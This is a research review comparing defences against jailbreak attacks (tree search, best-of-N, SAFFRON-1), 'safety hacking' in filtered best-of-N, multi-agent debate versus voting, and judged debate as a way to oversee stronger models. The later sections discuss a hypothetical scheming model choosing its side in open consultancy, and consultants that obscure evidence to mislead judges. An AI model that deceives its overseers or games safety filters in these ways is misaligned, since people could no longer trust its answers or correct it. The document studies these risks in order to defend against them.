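The researchers chose the ceilings on computation themselves, setting them at 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 TFLOP for lookahead search. With these ceilings, efficiency fell as the search widened, from 1.80 to 0.80 for beam search and from 0.24 to 0.16 for lookahead search. They concluded that more exploration makes a tree search less efficient.

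That conclusion depends on the ceilings. If the ceiling is above about 3,800 TFLOP for beam search, or 700 for lookahead, the wider search gets the better score. With a ceiling of 500 for both methods, lookahead scores about 2.0 at either setting and ranks above beam search, even though it let through more attacks. The formula also rewards having no defence. An undefended model that uses 1 TFLOP and fails to stop 90% of attacks would score 6.9. The plain curves of attack success against computation are much better evidence.

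The totals also leave some doubt about the cause. Doubling the candidates per reply can at most double the computation, even if all of it is scoring. But the total for beam search rose 2.6 times, so the wider search must also have processed more or longer replies. Qiu and colleagues do not report how much of each total went to the scorer.

### Why search can help in mathematics

Qiu and colleagues gave two reasons why methods that work for reasoning did worse here. The scorer calls use a lot of compute, and replies to harmful requests are open-ended, so a system cannot take a majority vote among its candidates as it can with mathematics problems, which have a fixed answer.

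The voting explanation can't be the whole story, because Rebase also beat sampling in mathematics without a vote. When Wu and colleagues returned the single highest-scoring answer, a 7B model solved 45.4% of problems with Rebase and 40.3% with ordinary best-of-N, both with 32 samples. (Rebase used about 25% more computation.)

The compute explanation fits better. A search in mathematics usually calls the scorer once per step of a solution, and a step in Wu and colleagues' experiments could be up to 256 tokens long. The searches that Qiu and colleagues describe call it for every candidate token. Wu and colleagues also list the same FLOPs for best-of-N as for majority voting, which needs no scorer, so they seem to have left the scorer out of their totals. Their scorer had 34 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the 7B model that generated the answers.

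Tree search doesn't always win in mathematics either. Wu and colleagues found that Monte Carlo tree search did worse than sampling at every budget. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, which measured budgets in samples, beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind it at large ones, apparently because it exploited the scorer's errors. Lookahead search generally did worst.

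A third explanation is that scorers are bad at judging unfinished text. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) changes the scorer while holding the model and search algorithm fixed. When the search ranked partial solutions by the probability the model gave them, a beam of 4 left one model's accuracy flat and lowered that of two others by 3.9 and 5.4 points. When a reward model trained to judge individual steps ranked them instead, all three improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The problem may be worse for general alignment scores. *TreeBoN* (2024) found that, for replies longer than 128 tokens, a reward model's score for the first third of a reply had little correlation with its score for the whole. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues added lookahead to DeAL because it is hard to tell from a few words whether a reply will be harmless.

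### One call for all next tokens

Qiu and colleagues' SAFFRON-1 is a beam search with a different scorer. Its scorer takes a partial reply and predicts a score for every possible next token at once, whereas an ordinary scorer takes a partial reply plus one candidate token and returns one score. With 8 replies in the beam, a 32-token answer therefore takes about 8 × 32 = 256 scorer calls, however many candidates the search considers, instead of 1,024. At each step, the search considers only the model's most likely tokens (roughly, those that together hold 80% of the probability) and keeps the highest-scoring extensions across the whole beam.

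To train the scorer, the researchers ran Llama Guard on the beginnings of conversations in a public dataset and recorded 4 million scores. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict each score before seeing the last token. For each example they could train only the prediction for the token that came next in the dataset, because they had no scores for the alternatives. Tokens that never occur in the dataset get no training signal, so the search excludes them. On a scale from about −10 to +10, most predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's score. Since the new scorer imitates Llama Guard, the gain from SAFFRON-1 is unlikely to come from better safety scores.

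SAFFRON-1 also caches the language model's intermediate results for text it has already read, so that replies with the same beginning can share them. This saves computation for any method that produces many replies to one prompt, so giving it only to SAFFRON-1 would have exaggerated the benefit of the new scorer. Qiu and colleagues therefore gave best-of-N the same caching in their plot of attack success against computation. SAFFRON-1 still reached an attack success rate of about 0.4 with 60 TFLOP, while best-of-N needed about 190. They do not say whether the older tree searches also had the shared cache. If those searches lacked it, that explains part of their worse performance, because their replies share long beginnings and would benefit a lot from caching.

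In the main test, the researchers set every method to use about as much computation as best-of-32:

| Defence | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Lookahead search (DeAL) | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search (Rebase) | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-32 | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Ai2 Refusals has 200 prompts, and the rates in the last column are consistent with a set of 330, so these results are much more reliable than the first ones. On Harmful HEx-PHI, best-of-32 beats beam search by 18 points and loses to SAFFRON-1 by 17, and both gaps are more than four standard errors. The difference between the two older tree searches could be due to chance. Attack success kept falling as SAFFRON-1 used a wider beam, from 82.7% with one reply to 33.6% with 64.

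SAFFRON-1 is the best evidence that tree search lost to best-of-N because its scoring calls used too much compute. SAFFRON-1 is a tree search guided by imitations of Llama Guard's scores for unfinished text, and it beat best-of-N once those calls took little compute. The scores must therefore carry useful information, at least in replies of 32 tokens, though this may not hold in longer replies, where *TreeBoN* found the weak correlation.

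The comparison leaves out the cost of training the new scorer, for which Qiu and colleagues give no figure. A rough estimate is possible. Suppose the 4 million text beginnings average 64 tokens, since training used at most the first 128 tokens of each conversation. Scoring takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token and training at most about 6, so for a model with a billion parameters the total is

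$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 64 \times 4\times 10^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

or 2 million TFLOP. SAFFRON-1 saves about 130 TFLOP per prompt compared with best-of-N at equal safety, so the training pays for itself after roughly 16,000 prompts. A public chatbot would get there quickly, but the two test sets together have only about 530 prompts. Failed training runs would raise the figure, and a model that divides text into different tokens needs a new scorer. Any of these defences is also expensive next to having none, because an undefended 32-token reply from an 8B model takes only about 1 TFLOP.

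The older searches also ran with settings their inventors had suggested for other tasks, while SAFFRON-1 had to write at least 16 tokens. The researchers did not test how much this rule or the limit on candidate tokens contributed. They also do not name the judge that decided which attacks succeeded. If it was Llama Guard or a similar model, the results could favour whichever method searches hardest for replies that Llama Guard rates highly. The researchers did not measure refusals of harmless requests. For harmful requests only, they compared the wording of refusals with those from DeepAlign, a defence that works through training, and found SAFFRON-1's more varied and sometimes more helpful.

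*ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a later defence that combines beam search with guidance from a second, safety-trained model, includes some of these checks. Replacing the second model with a version without safety training removed about half the safety gain on Llama 3.1 8B, and the search accounted for the rest. The full system used about five times as much compute as normal generation and refused 22% to 26% of harmless requests on two tests.

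### More samples with an imperfect safety scorer

These experiments selected the reply by safety score alone. A chatbot also has to be useful, so a developer might use the safety scorer as a filter and a separate reward model to pick the best of the answers that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) showed in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that drawing more samples can make this system less safe. They define safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe.

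Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to some request are unsafe, pass the filter by mistake, and get a higher reward than any safe answer. The system returns one of them whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^N$$

If each sample independently has a 1% chance of being a harmful answer that the filter misses, the chance of at least one such answer is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. A filter that is very accurate on average can still fail, because the reward model can select one of the filter's rare mistakes. This failure is related to reward overoptimisation, but the damage depends on both the filter and the reward model. If the reward model scores safe answers highest, more samples can make the system safer.

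Wachi and colleagues found that drawing more samples could make the returned answers more or less safe, depending on which reward model picked them. They drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful test prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 8B, and used the HarmBench classifier to decide which were unsafe. When a reward model named Beaver picked the answer, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With Skywork, another reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

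This comparison is unusually well controlled, because the answers, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were identical for both reward models. With 256 samples, the system had only unsafe answers left to choose from in 1.6% of cases under either reward model. It chose an unsafe answer over an available safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, which accounts for the whole difference in failure rates. The labels may still be biased, since the HarmBench judge misses more harmful answers in some writing styles than in others, and a reward model could happen to prefer those styles.

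Wachi and colleagues also tested a more cautious rule, which picks from several highly rated answers instead of always taking the top one. They proved a limit on how much this rule can amplify the filter's mistakes, however many answers are sampled. But the rule cannot remove those mistakes, and with Skywork it returned unsafe answers more often than plain selection did (8.7% against 6.8%). The theory assumes that the model's answers are sampled independently, so it does not cover tree search. The researchers suspect that repeatedly steering a search towards high scores could amplify the filter's mistakes even more, but they have not tested this.

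## Multi-agent debate against independent samples from one model

Best-of-N and tree search need a scorer to choose among candidate answers. Multi-agent debate does without one. A debate among five copies of a model, called agents, usually runs like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with the other four agents' answers and reasoning, and keeps or changes its own answer.
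3. The system returns the answer that most agents give at the end.

Longer debates repeat step 2. The aim is a more accurate answer, whereas in judged debate two models try to persuade a weaker judge.

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and reported gains on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. A model that invents a date will often give a different one the next time it is asked, so comparing answers might expose the conflict and lead the agents to drop the claim. An agent that has made a mistake might also correct it after reading another agent's correct working.

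Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) observes in *PACE* that researchers often compare multi-agent debate with a single model call, even though five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls. A gain over one call could come from the discussion or just from having five answers to vote on. If a model is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time without any discussion.

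### The challenge of 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated Du and colleagues' debate experiment with the same prompts, three agents and a version of GPT-3.5. They used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, instead of the original 100. They then compared debate with self-consistency, a plain majority vote, using the same number of answers for each.

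| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Du and colleagues had also compared debate with a vote, but over only three answers, one per agent. Debate beats that vote by a small margin that could be due to chance. When debate and the vote each use nine answers, debate loses by 5 points, or almost four standard errors. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is another way of finding an answer that many samples agree on, with the model doing the counting. Their comparison covered one model and one task, far fewer than the experiments of 2025 and 2026.

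### Splitting the gain in two

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five agents on seven question-answering tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It compared each debate with a majority vote over the five answers the agents gave before any discussion, so the vote had the same model, question and first prompt as the debate and lacked only the later rounds.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses their averages to illustrate an accounting identity. Let $p$ be accuracy, and let $f$ be the best accuracy that a system without communication could reach with the debate's resources. Then

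$$p_{\text{debate}} - p_{\text{single}} = \underbrace{\big[p_{\text{debate}} - f\big]}_{\text{coordination effect}} + \underbrace{\big[f - p_{\text{single}}\big]}_{\text{compute effect}}$$

The left side is the package gain, and the coordination effect is the method effect of debating. Nobody can measure $f$ exactly, so the five-answer vote stands in for it. Averaged over both models and all seven tasks, a single answer was right 0.670 of the time, the debate 0.715 and the vote 0.747. To within rounding,

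$$0.045 = -0.031 + 0.076$$

The apparent gain of 4.5 points thus combines a gain of 7.6 points from extra answers with a loss of 3.1 points from the discussion. The discussion's true effect may be worse, because a vote over more answers might have scored higher. Choi and colleagues don't count the initial answers as a round, so their two-round debate makes 15 calls, while the vote makes only 5.

The gap between debate and voting varies widely by task. On simple arithmetic, Qwen was right 99% of the time with voting and 76% with debate. The two mathematics tasks account for almost all of debate's 3.1-point loss. On the other five tasks, debate and voting differ by less than a tenth of a point on average, and both beat a single answer by about 5 points. Longer debates did worse, with the overall average falling to 0.691 after five rounds of exchange.

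Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents change their minds. Suppose an agent's beliefs have a total weight of $S$, with a share $p$ on the correct answer. It reads $n$ answers and adds one unit of weight for each. If those answers are correct with probability $p$ on average, the agent's expected new share is

$$\frac{Sp + np}{S+n} = p$$

During debate, individual agents move towards or away from the correct answer, but their expected accuracy does not change. This kind of process is called a martingale.

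The model treats a peer's message only as a vote and ignores the quality of its argument, which debate was meant to exploit. Real agents do somewhat better than the model implies. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found that agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. But even when individual agents improve, the group's answer may not. If three of five agents start with the right answer and persuade the other two, average accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but a majority vote without debate would also have returned the right answer.

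Choi and colleagues also changed the rules of debate. When agents sometimes copied the majority answer from the previous round, Qwen's average rose from 0.733 to 0.763, still slightly below the 0.769 from a plain vote.

### Nine turns of debate or nine votes

Ferreira and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 23 open models ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each task had 100 questions.

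| Task | Single answer | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points wherever there was room to improve. When debate was compared with a vote among nine independent samples, the only statistically significant difference was on common sense, where voting did better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because agents have to read one another's answers, and took 1.6 times as long.

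Two technical errors made the comparison unfair and nearly changed these results, even though debate and voting used the same number of answers. In the first, some models wrote such long reasoning that after a few rounds the transcript filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. Debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points, but the gap fell to 0.06 when the researchers reran the affected tests with larger windows. The second error favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate led by 3.2 points, but several models were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer and independent samples were running out of tokens. With the full limit, debate trailed by 0.6 points.

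The task most relevant to the original claim about factuality is writing biographies of 40 computer scientists. Judges checked each claim against a reference article. Among the claims they could verify, 54.6% were correct in single biographies, 55.6% in debates and 64.6% in the nine-sample control. The last figure exaggerates the advantage of sampling, because the researchers pooled the claims from nine separate biographies before scoring them. Pooling reduces the effect of an unusually bad draft, but it doesn't produce a single readable biography. Debate's small gain of 1 percentage point over a single biography is easier to interpret.

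A majority vote cannot combine free-form texts such as biographies, so for these Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a control in which one more model call reads all the independent samples and writes the final answer. The samples and the extra call together use the same number of tokens as the debate.

### What one debate costs in samples

A control with equal numbers of answers gives debate more tokens. To find how many single samples cost as much as one debate, let a sample use $c$ tokens of prompt and $\ell$ tokens of answer. With $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, counting the first answers as a round, the debate makes $KT$ calls of that size. From the second round on, each agent also reads $K-1$ answers of $\ell$ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

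$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

Five agents over two rounds with prompts and answers of equal length ($r = 0.5$) use as many tokens as 10 + 10 = 20 samples. A third round raises this to 35. The formula assumes that agents read only the previous round, and it weights tokens read and written equally. If a developer pays less for input than for output, the equivalent number of samples is lower.

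Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens per question. The 95% interval for the difference runs from debate scoring 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher, so a small benefit from debate remains possible.

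The experiment included a placebo debate in which agents read messages about unrelated questions. It scored 55.0%, so the content of the real messages was worth at most a couple of points. The discussion had a much larger effect on how often the agents agreed. After the debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples, so a person who takes agreement as a sign of truth would be misled far more often by the debate.

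*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found similar conformity in teams of ten small models, where agents adopted the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time. To isolate the effect of reading peers' answers, a control gave agents the same request to revise but showed them only their own previous answer. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as this control, and its accuracy was equal or lower.

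### Reading instead of thinking

In *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), reading and reasoning have to share one window of $W$ tokens. With $n$ agents, messages of $m$ tokens, a question of $q$ tokens and a fixed overhead of $c$, an agent has

$$g = W - q - c - (n-1)m$$

tokens left to reason in. In a window of 2,000 tokens, with 200 for the question and overhead and 300 per message, one of five debaters has 600 tokens for its own reasoning, while a voter who reads no messages has 1,800.

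Debate can still win if the messages are useful enough. Let $p_{\max}$ be a model's accuracy with unlimited room, $\phi(g)$ the fraction of that accuracy it reaches with $g$ tokens, and $\Delta p_{\max}$ the amount by which reading peers raises the ceiling. In the researchers' theory, debate can beat voting only if

$$\Delta p_{\max}\,\phi(g_{\text{debate}}) > p_{\max}\big[\phi(g_{\text{vote}}) - \phi(g_{\text{debate}})\big]$$

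If the ceiling is 80%, and the voter reaches 98% of it while the debater reaches only 75%, reading has to raise the debater's ceiling by almost 25 points for the debater to match the voter. In a large window, where they might reach 99% and 98%, an increase of less than 1 point is enough.

Nguyen and colleagues compared voting and debate at 980 combinations of model, task, context window and group size, using five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting matched or beat debate at 93% of them. Voting was significantly better at 57% and debate at 0.5%, with no clear difference at the rest. These percentages depend on how many small windows the researchers included, because voting led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens but by less than 1 point from 6,000 upwards. They also found that peer messages had small effects, in both directions, on the best achievable performance. So debate's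 large losses come from a lack of room in the context window, and the near-ties in large windows are better evidence about discussion itself.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) instead gave the single model and the debate the same allowance of thinking tokens, which a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. The single model could use the whole allowance in one call, while the debate had to divide it among its agents. Each question required linking several facts. The scores below are averages over four models and two datasets.

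| Thinking tokens allowed | Single call | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, neither system can reason usefully. From 500 tokens upwards, the single call is slightly ahead, although debate nearly catches up at the largest allowances. The single call involves no voting, so the result suggests that one longer chain of reasoning can replace the discussion, at least on these questions.

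### A better prompt for the single model

Tran and Kiela capped the number of tokens, but single calls often left much of the allowance unused. When allowed 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically wrote fewer than 300 in a single call, but about 500 as a chain of agents that handled the question step by step. Tran and Kiela therefore tried a prompt that told the single model to list ambiguities and weigh possible interpretations before answering.

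On one dataset, with 5,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% in a single call with the ordinary prompt and 47.0% in a debate. The longer prompt raised the single-call score to 45.5%, which removes most of debate's lead. But on the other dataset, with 500 tokens allowed, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 60% to 45%.

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in self-correction, where one model criticises and rewrites its own answer. An earlier team had reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task of writing text under set constraints, but their correction prompt described the task better than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put that information in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also cites work by Qineng Wang and colleagues (2024), in which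 one agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best discussion method. Debate prompts often contain advice about checking and comparing answers, so a fair control should give the single model any of that advice it can use.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed the published tables of nine studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. The tables cover 516 distinct multi-agent configurations, many of which are not debates, such as systems in which a planner divides the work among other agents. Among the comparisons where a study reported both a single answer and a sampled baseline such as a vote, the multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123. In 53 of those 123, it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer were clearly larger than chance would explain.

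Across 474 comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74% of cases. They did worse on average in all eight studies that had such baselines. In the ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, which compared systems at roughly similar cost, the multi-agent systems scored 2 points higher.

These figures describe the nine studies and should not be used as an estimate for the whole field. Six of the nine set out to test multi-agent systems sceptically, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The effect also varied so much that, in the statistical model, the range of plausible results for a new study runs from clearly negative to moderately positive. One method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

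### Agents with different evidence

In most of these experiments, every agent reads the same question and nothing else. Information theory then limits what discussion can add. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the text that all agents read, $X_1,\dots,X_K$ their private evidence and $H$ the transcript. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that

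$$I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}})=0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(Y;H\mid X_{\text{shared}})=0$$

Each message depends only on the sender's private evidence, earlier messages and random choices. If the agents' private evidence adds no information about the answer, their messages can't add any either.

Debate could still help when agents share a prompt, because a message can save the reader work without adding new information in this sense. For example, the number 8,051 already determines its factors, but the message "83 × 97" saves the reader from having to find them. Real models have limited computation and can benefit from such help. Experiments would have to test whether debate provides more of it than voting does with the same compute.

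Debate should have its best chance when agents know different things. To test this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice among four candidates. All agents saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, the decoy. Six more criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. The results over 200 problems were:

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vote over 30 answers, each from partial evidence | 1.0% |
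| Vote over 5 answers, each from partial evidence | 7.7% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Placebo debate, with messages about other problems | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% |

Debate clearly beat the 30-answer vote, which used about the same number of tokens. But most agents start with the decoy, so adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win, and almost anything that disturbs the agents' initial answers would help. Placebo messages, which were about unrelated problems, helped more than the real ones. When all four peers named the decoy, an agent that also favoured it gave it up only 4% of the time in the real debate, but 63% of the time after placebo messages.

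In 94% of problems, at least one agent in the debate left out some of its private criteria. The single call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, against 23,604 for the debate. A developer who can put all the evidence into one prompt should do so. Debate would be worth testing where this is impossible, perhaps because the documents are too long or some are confidential, but the agents would first have to report their evidence reliably.

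### Where debate came out ahead

A few controlled comparisons favour debate. Ferreira and colleagues formed teams from different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over independent answers from the same models. Debate scored 1 point lower on average across 80 teams of three. It scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU (95% interval 0.9 to 4.6) among teams of five agents drawn from four models, with the weakest model used twice. Teams of three strong models also gained 0.4 points on average. Some of these wins may be luck, since there were dozens of comparisons, but different models make different mistakes, so debate between them might correct more errors than debate between copies of one model.

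Choi and colleagues found that debate led by about 2 points on medical questions when agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. They also used data from safety training to test how well models predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Debate beat voting on this task by 1 point with Qwen and almost 3 with Llama, but these differences could be due to chance.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) examines which questions benefit from debate. It compares a single answer, a vote over three answers and a two-agent debate under the same limit of 960 generated tokens. On 300 questions that required several linked facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with voting. Debate used far more of its limit than voting did, so some of that lead may come from extra computation. With another small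 model, Ministral 3 8B, debate came last on the same questions. On school mathematics, debate was never the best method for either model.

Debate helped Llama mainly when all three votes differed. It corrected the answer in 16 of those 74 cases and made it wrong in 2, whereas its gains and losses roughly cancelled when at least two votes agreed. Hu and colleagues therefore tried voting first and debating only after a three-way split. This beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, gains too small to rule out chance with 300 questions. The rule also skips debate on many questions where it would have helped, because the three votes often agree on a wrong answer.

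## Judged debate: what the judge sees, how strong it is and how much is spent

Judged debate, unlike multi-agent debate, is meant to let a person or a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. If so, a judge can pick the right answer to a question they could not answer alone, and developers can use the verdicts to reward honest answers that they cannot check themselves.

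To test the idea, researchers take questions with known answers and measure how often the judge picks correctly under different conditions:

| Condition | What the judge gets |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and two possible answers |
| Direct answering with the text | The same, plus the document that contains the answer |
| Consultancy | One strong model arguing for an answer that the researchers assign at random |
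| Open consultancy | One strong model arguing for the answer it chooses |
| Double consultancy | Two strong models, each making its own case without replying to the other |
| Debate | Two strong models that argue for different answers and reply to each other |

Unlike a judge who answers directly, a debate judge receives evidence, reads a stronger model's reasoning, hears both sides and sees each side attack the other. Only the attacks are particular to debate, so the method effect is what they add when the judge already has the other three.

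### When the judge cannot read the text

The best-known positive result is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The paper used hard questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote from it, and a tool marked which quotes really appeared in the text. The debates had three rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and model judge.

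| Condition | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Direct answering with the text | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The human figure in the last row is an estimate from an earlier study, because Khan and colleagues did not run that condition with people.

Without the story or a debate, the model judge picked the right one of two answers 48% of the time, which is no better than chance, so any method that gave it evidence from the story would have helped. Debate raised its accuracy by 28 points, but giving it the story raised accuracy by 44. On this task debate was a partial substitute for reading, and a developer who can show the judge the text should do that instead.

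Consultancy also gives the judge evidence, and Khan and colleagues limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words, so debate's 22-point lead over consultancy does not come from giving the judge more to read. In both conditions, the strong models also used best-of-16 sampling to pick their most persuasive arguments. But in these experiments, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate and more persuasive consultants made it less accurate, so using best-of-16 for both favours debate. Debate would face a harder test if each condition used the number of samples that worked best for it.

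Khan and colleagues also controlled for how much work the human judges put in. Judges who can ask questions do more than judges who only read a transcript, so the experiment tested debate and consultancy both with and without questions. Debate beat consultancy either way, and letting judges question the debaters did not improve their accuracy. The researchers then read through the human judges' mistakes. Most often, the judge in consultancy had failed to draw the key quotes out of a consultant defending the wrong answer, while in debate the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes. Both are failures to get evidence to the judge, which fits the view that much of debate's benefit here came from giving judges access to evidence.

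In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, as before, only the debaters could see the text. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, and in these the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much weaker model, up to Gemini Pro 1.5. An accuracy near 70% on 128 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so the researchers pooled tasks of the same type when testing for significance.

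Debate beat consultancy on every task. Against direct answering, the result depended on access. Where the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but no judge did as well with debate as it did by reading the text. On the five text-only tasks without a hidden document, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
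| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. If they are right, debate has a small benefit or none when access is equal. There was no clear difference on the image questions either.

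### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Debate's most consistent result is its lead over consultancy, but consultancy is an easy opponent. Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer on a share $c$ of questions. The judge sides with the consultant with probability $a$ when the consultant is right and $b$ when the consultant is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

$$c\,a + (1-c)(1-b)$$

If researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, $c = 0.5$ and a judge who believes everything scores 50%. If the consultant chooses its own answer, $c$ is much higher. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 84% of Kenton and colleagues' text-only questions without a hidden document, so the same judge would score 84%. The comparison condition's score rises by 34 points, although the judge is no better at telling truth from falsehood.

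The random assignment is meant to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and to give researchers plenty of wrong arguments to study. But it is far from ordinary use, in which someone asks one model a question and decides whether to accept the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use has the same structure as consultancy, and attributes many of human judges' errors in consultancy experiments to consultants who obscure the relevant evidence.

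Kenton and colleagues reanalysed their data to see what happens when the model picks its side. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given when asked directly. For debate, they tracked the debater defending that answer. When the text was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, while the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

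Average accuracy hides a trade-off between accepting right answers and catching wrong ones. Judges accepted a consultant's choice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected a few more right answers but caught many more wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and catches 20% of wrong ones in open consultancy, compared with 85% and 50% in debate. If the strong model is right 84% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 83% in open consultancy and 79% in debate. If the model is right 60% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 65% in open consultancy and 71% in debate. The two methods break even when the model is right 75% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful where the strong model is often wrong, and average accuracy on questions the model mostly gets right will understate that benefit.

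Kenton and colleagues tested a weaker version of open consultancy than the one originally proposed. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that developers can let even a scheming model (one that secretly pursues its own aims) choose which side to argue, as long as they train it to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can. In training, the model picks an answer and defends it, an evaluator estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the model receives that estimate as its reward. If true answers are easier to defend, the model gets the highest reward by telling the truth. Roger said in the discussion under the forum version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the main open question was whether a model trained this way does best by arguing for the side it believes. Kenton and colleagues' results don't address this question, because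 answering it probably requires fine-tuning.

Akbir Khan, first author of the science-fiction experiments, doubts that the proposal would work. He can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge might accept whichever one he presents. A convincing argument is therefore not enough when the judge is weak. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and can accept only one. Double consultancy also lets the judge compare both arguments, even if their writers never reply to each other.

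### Judges who could simply defer

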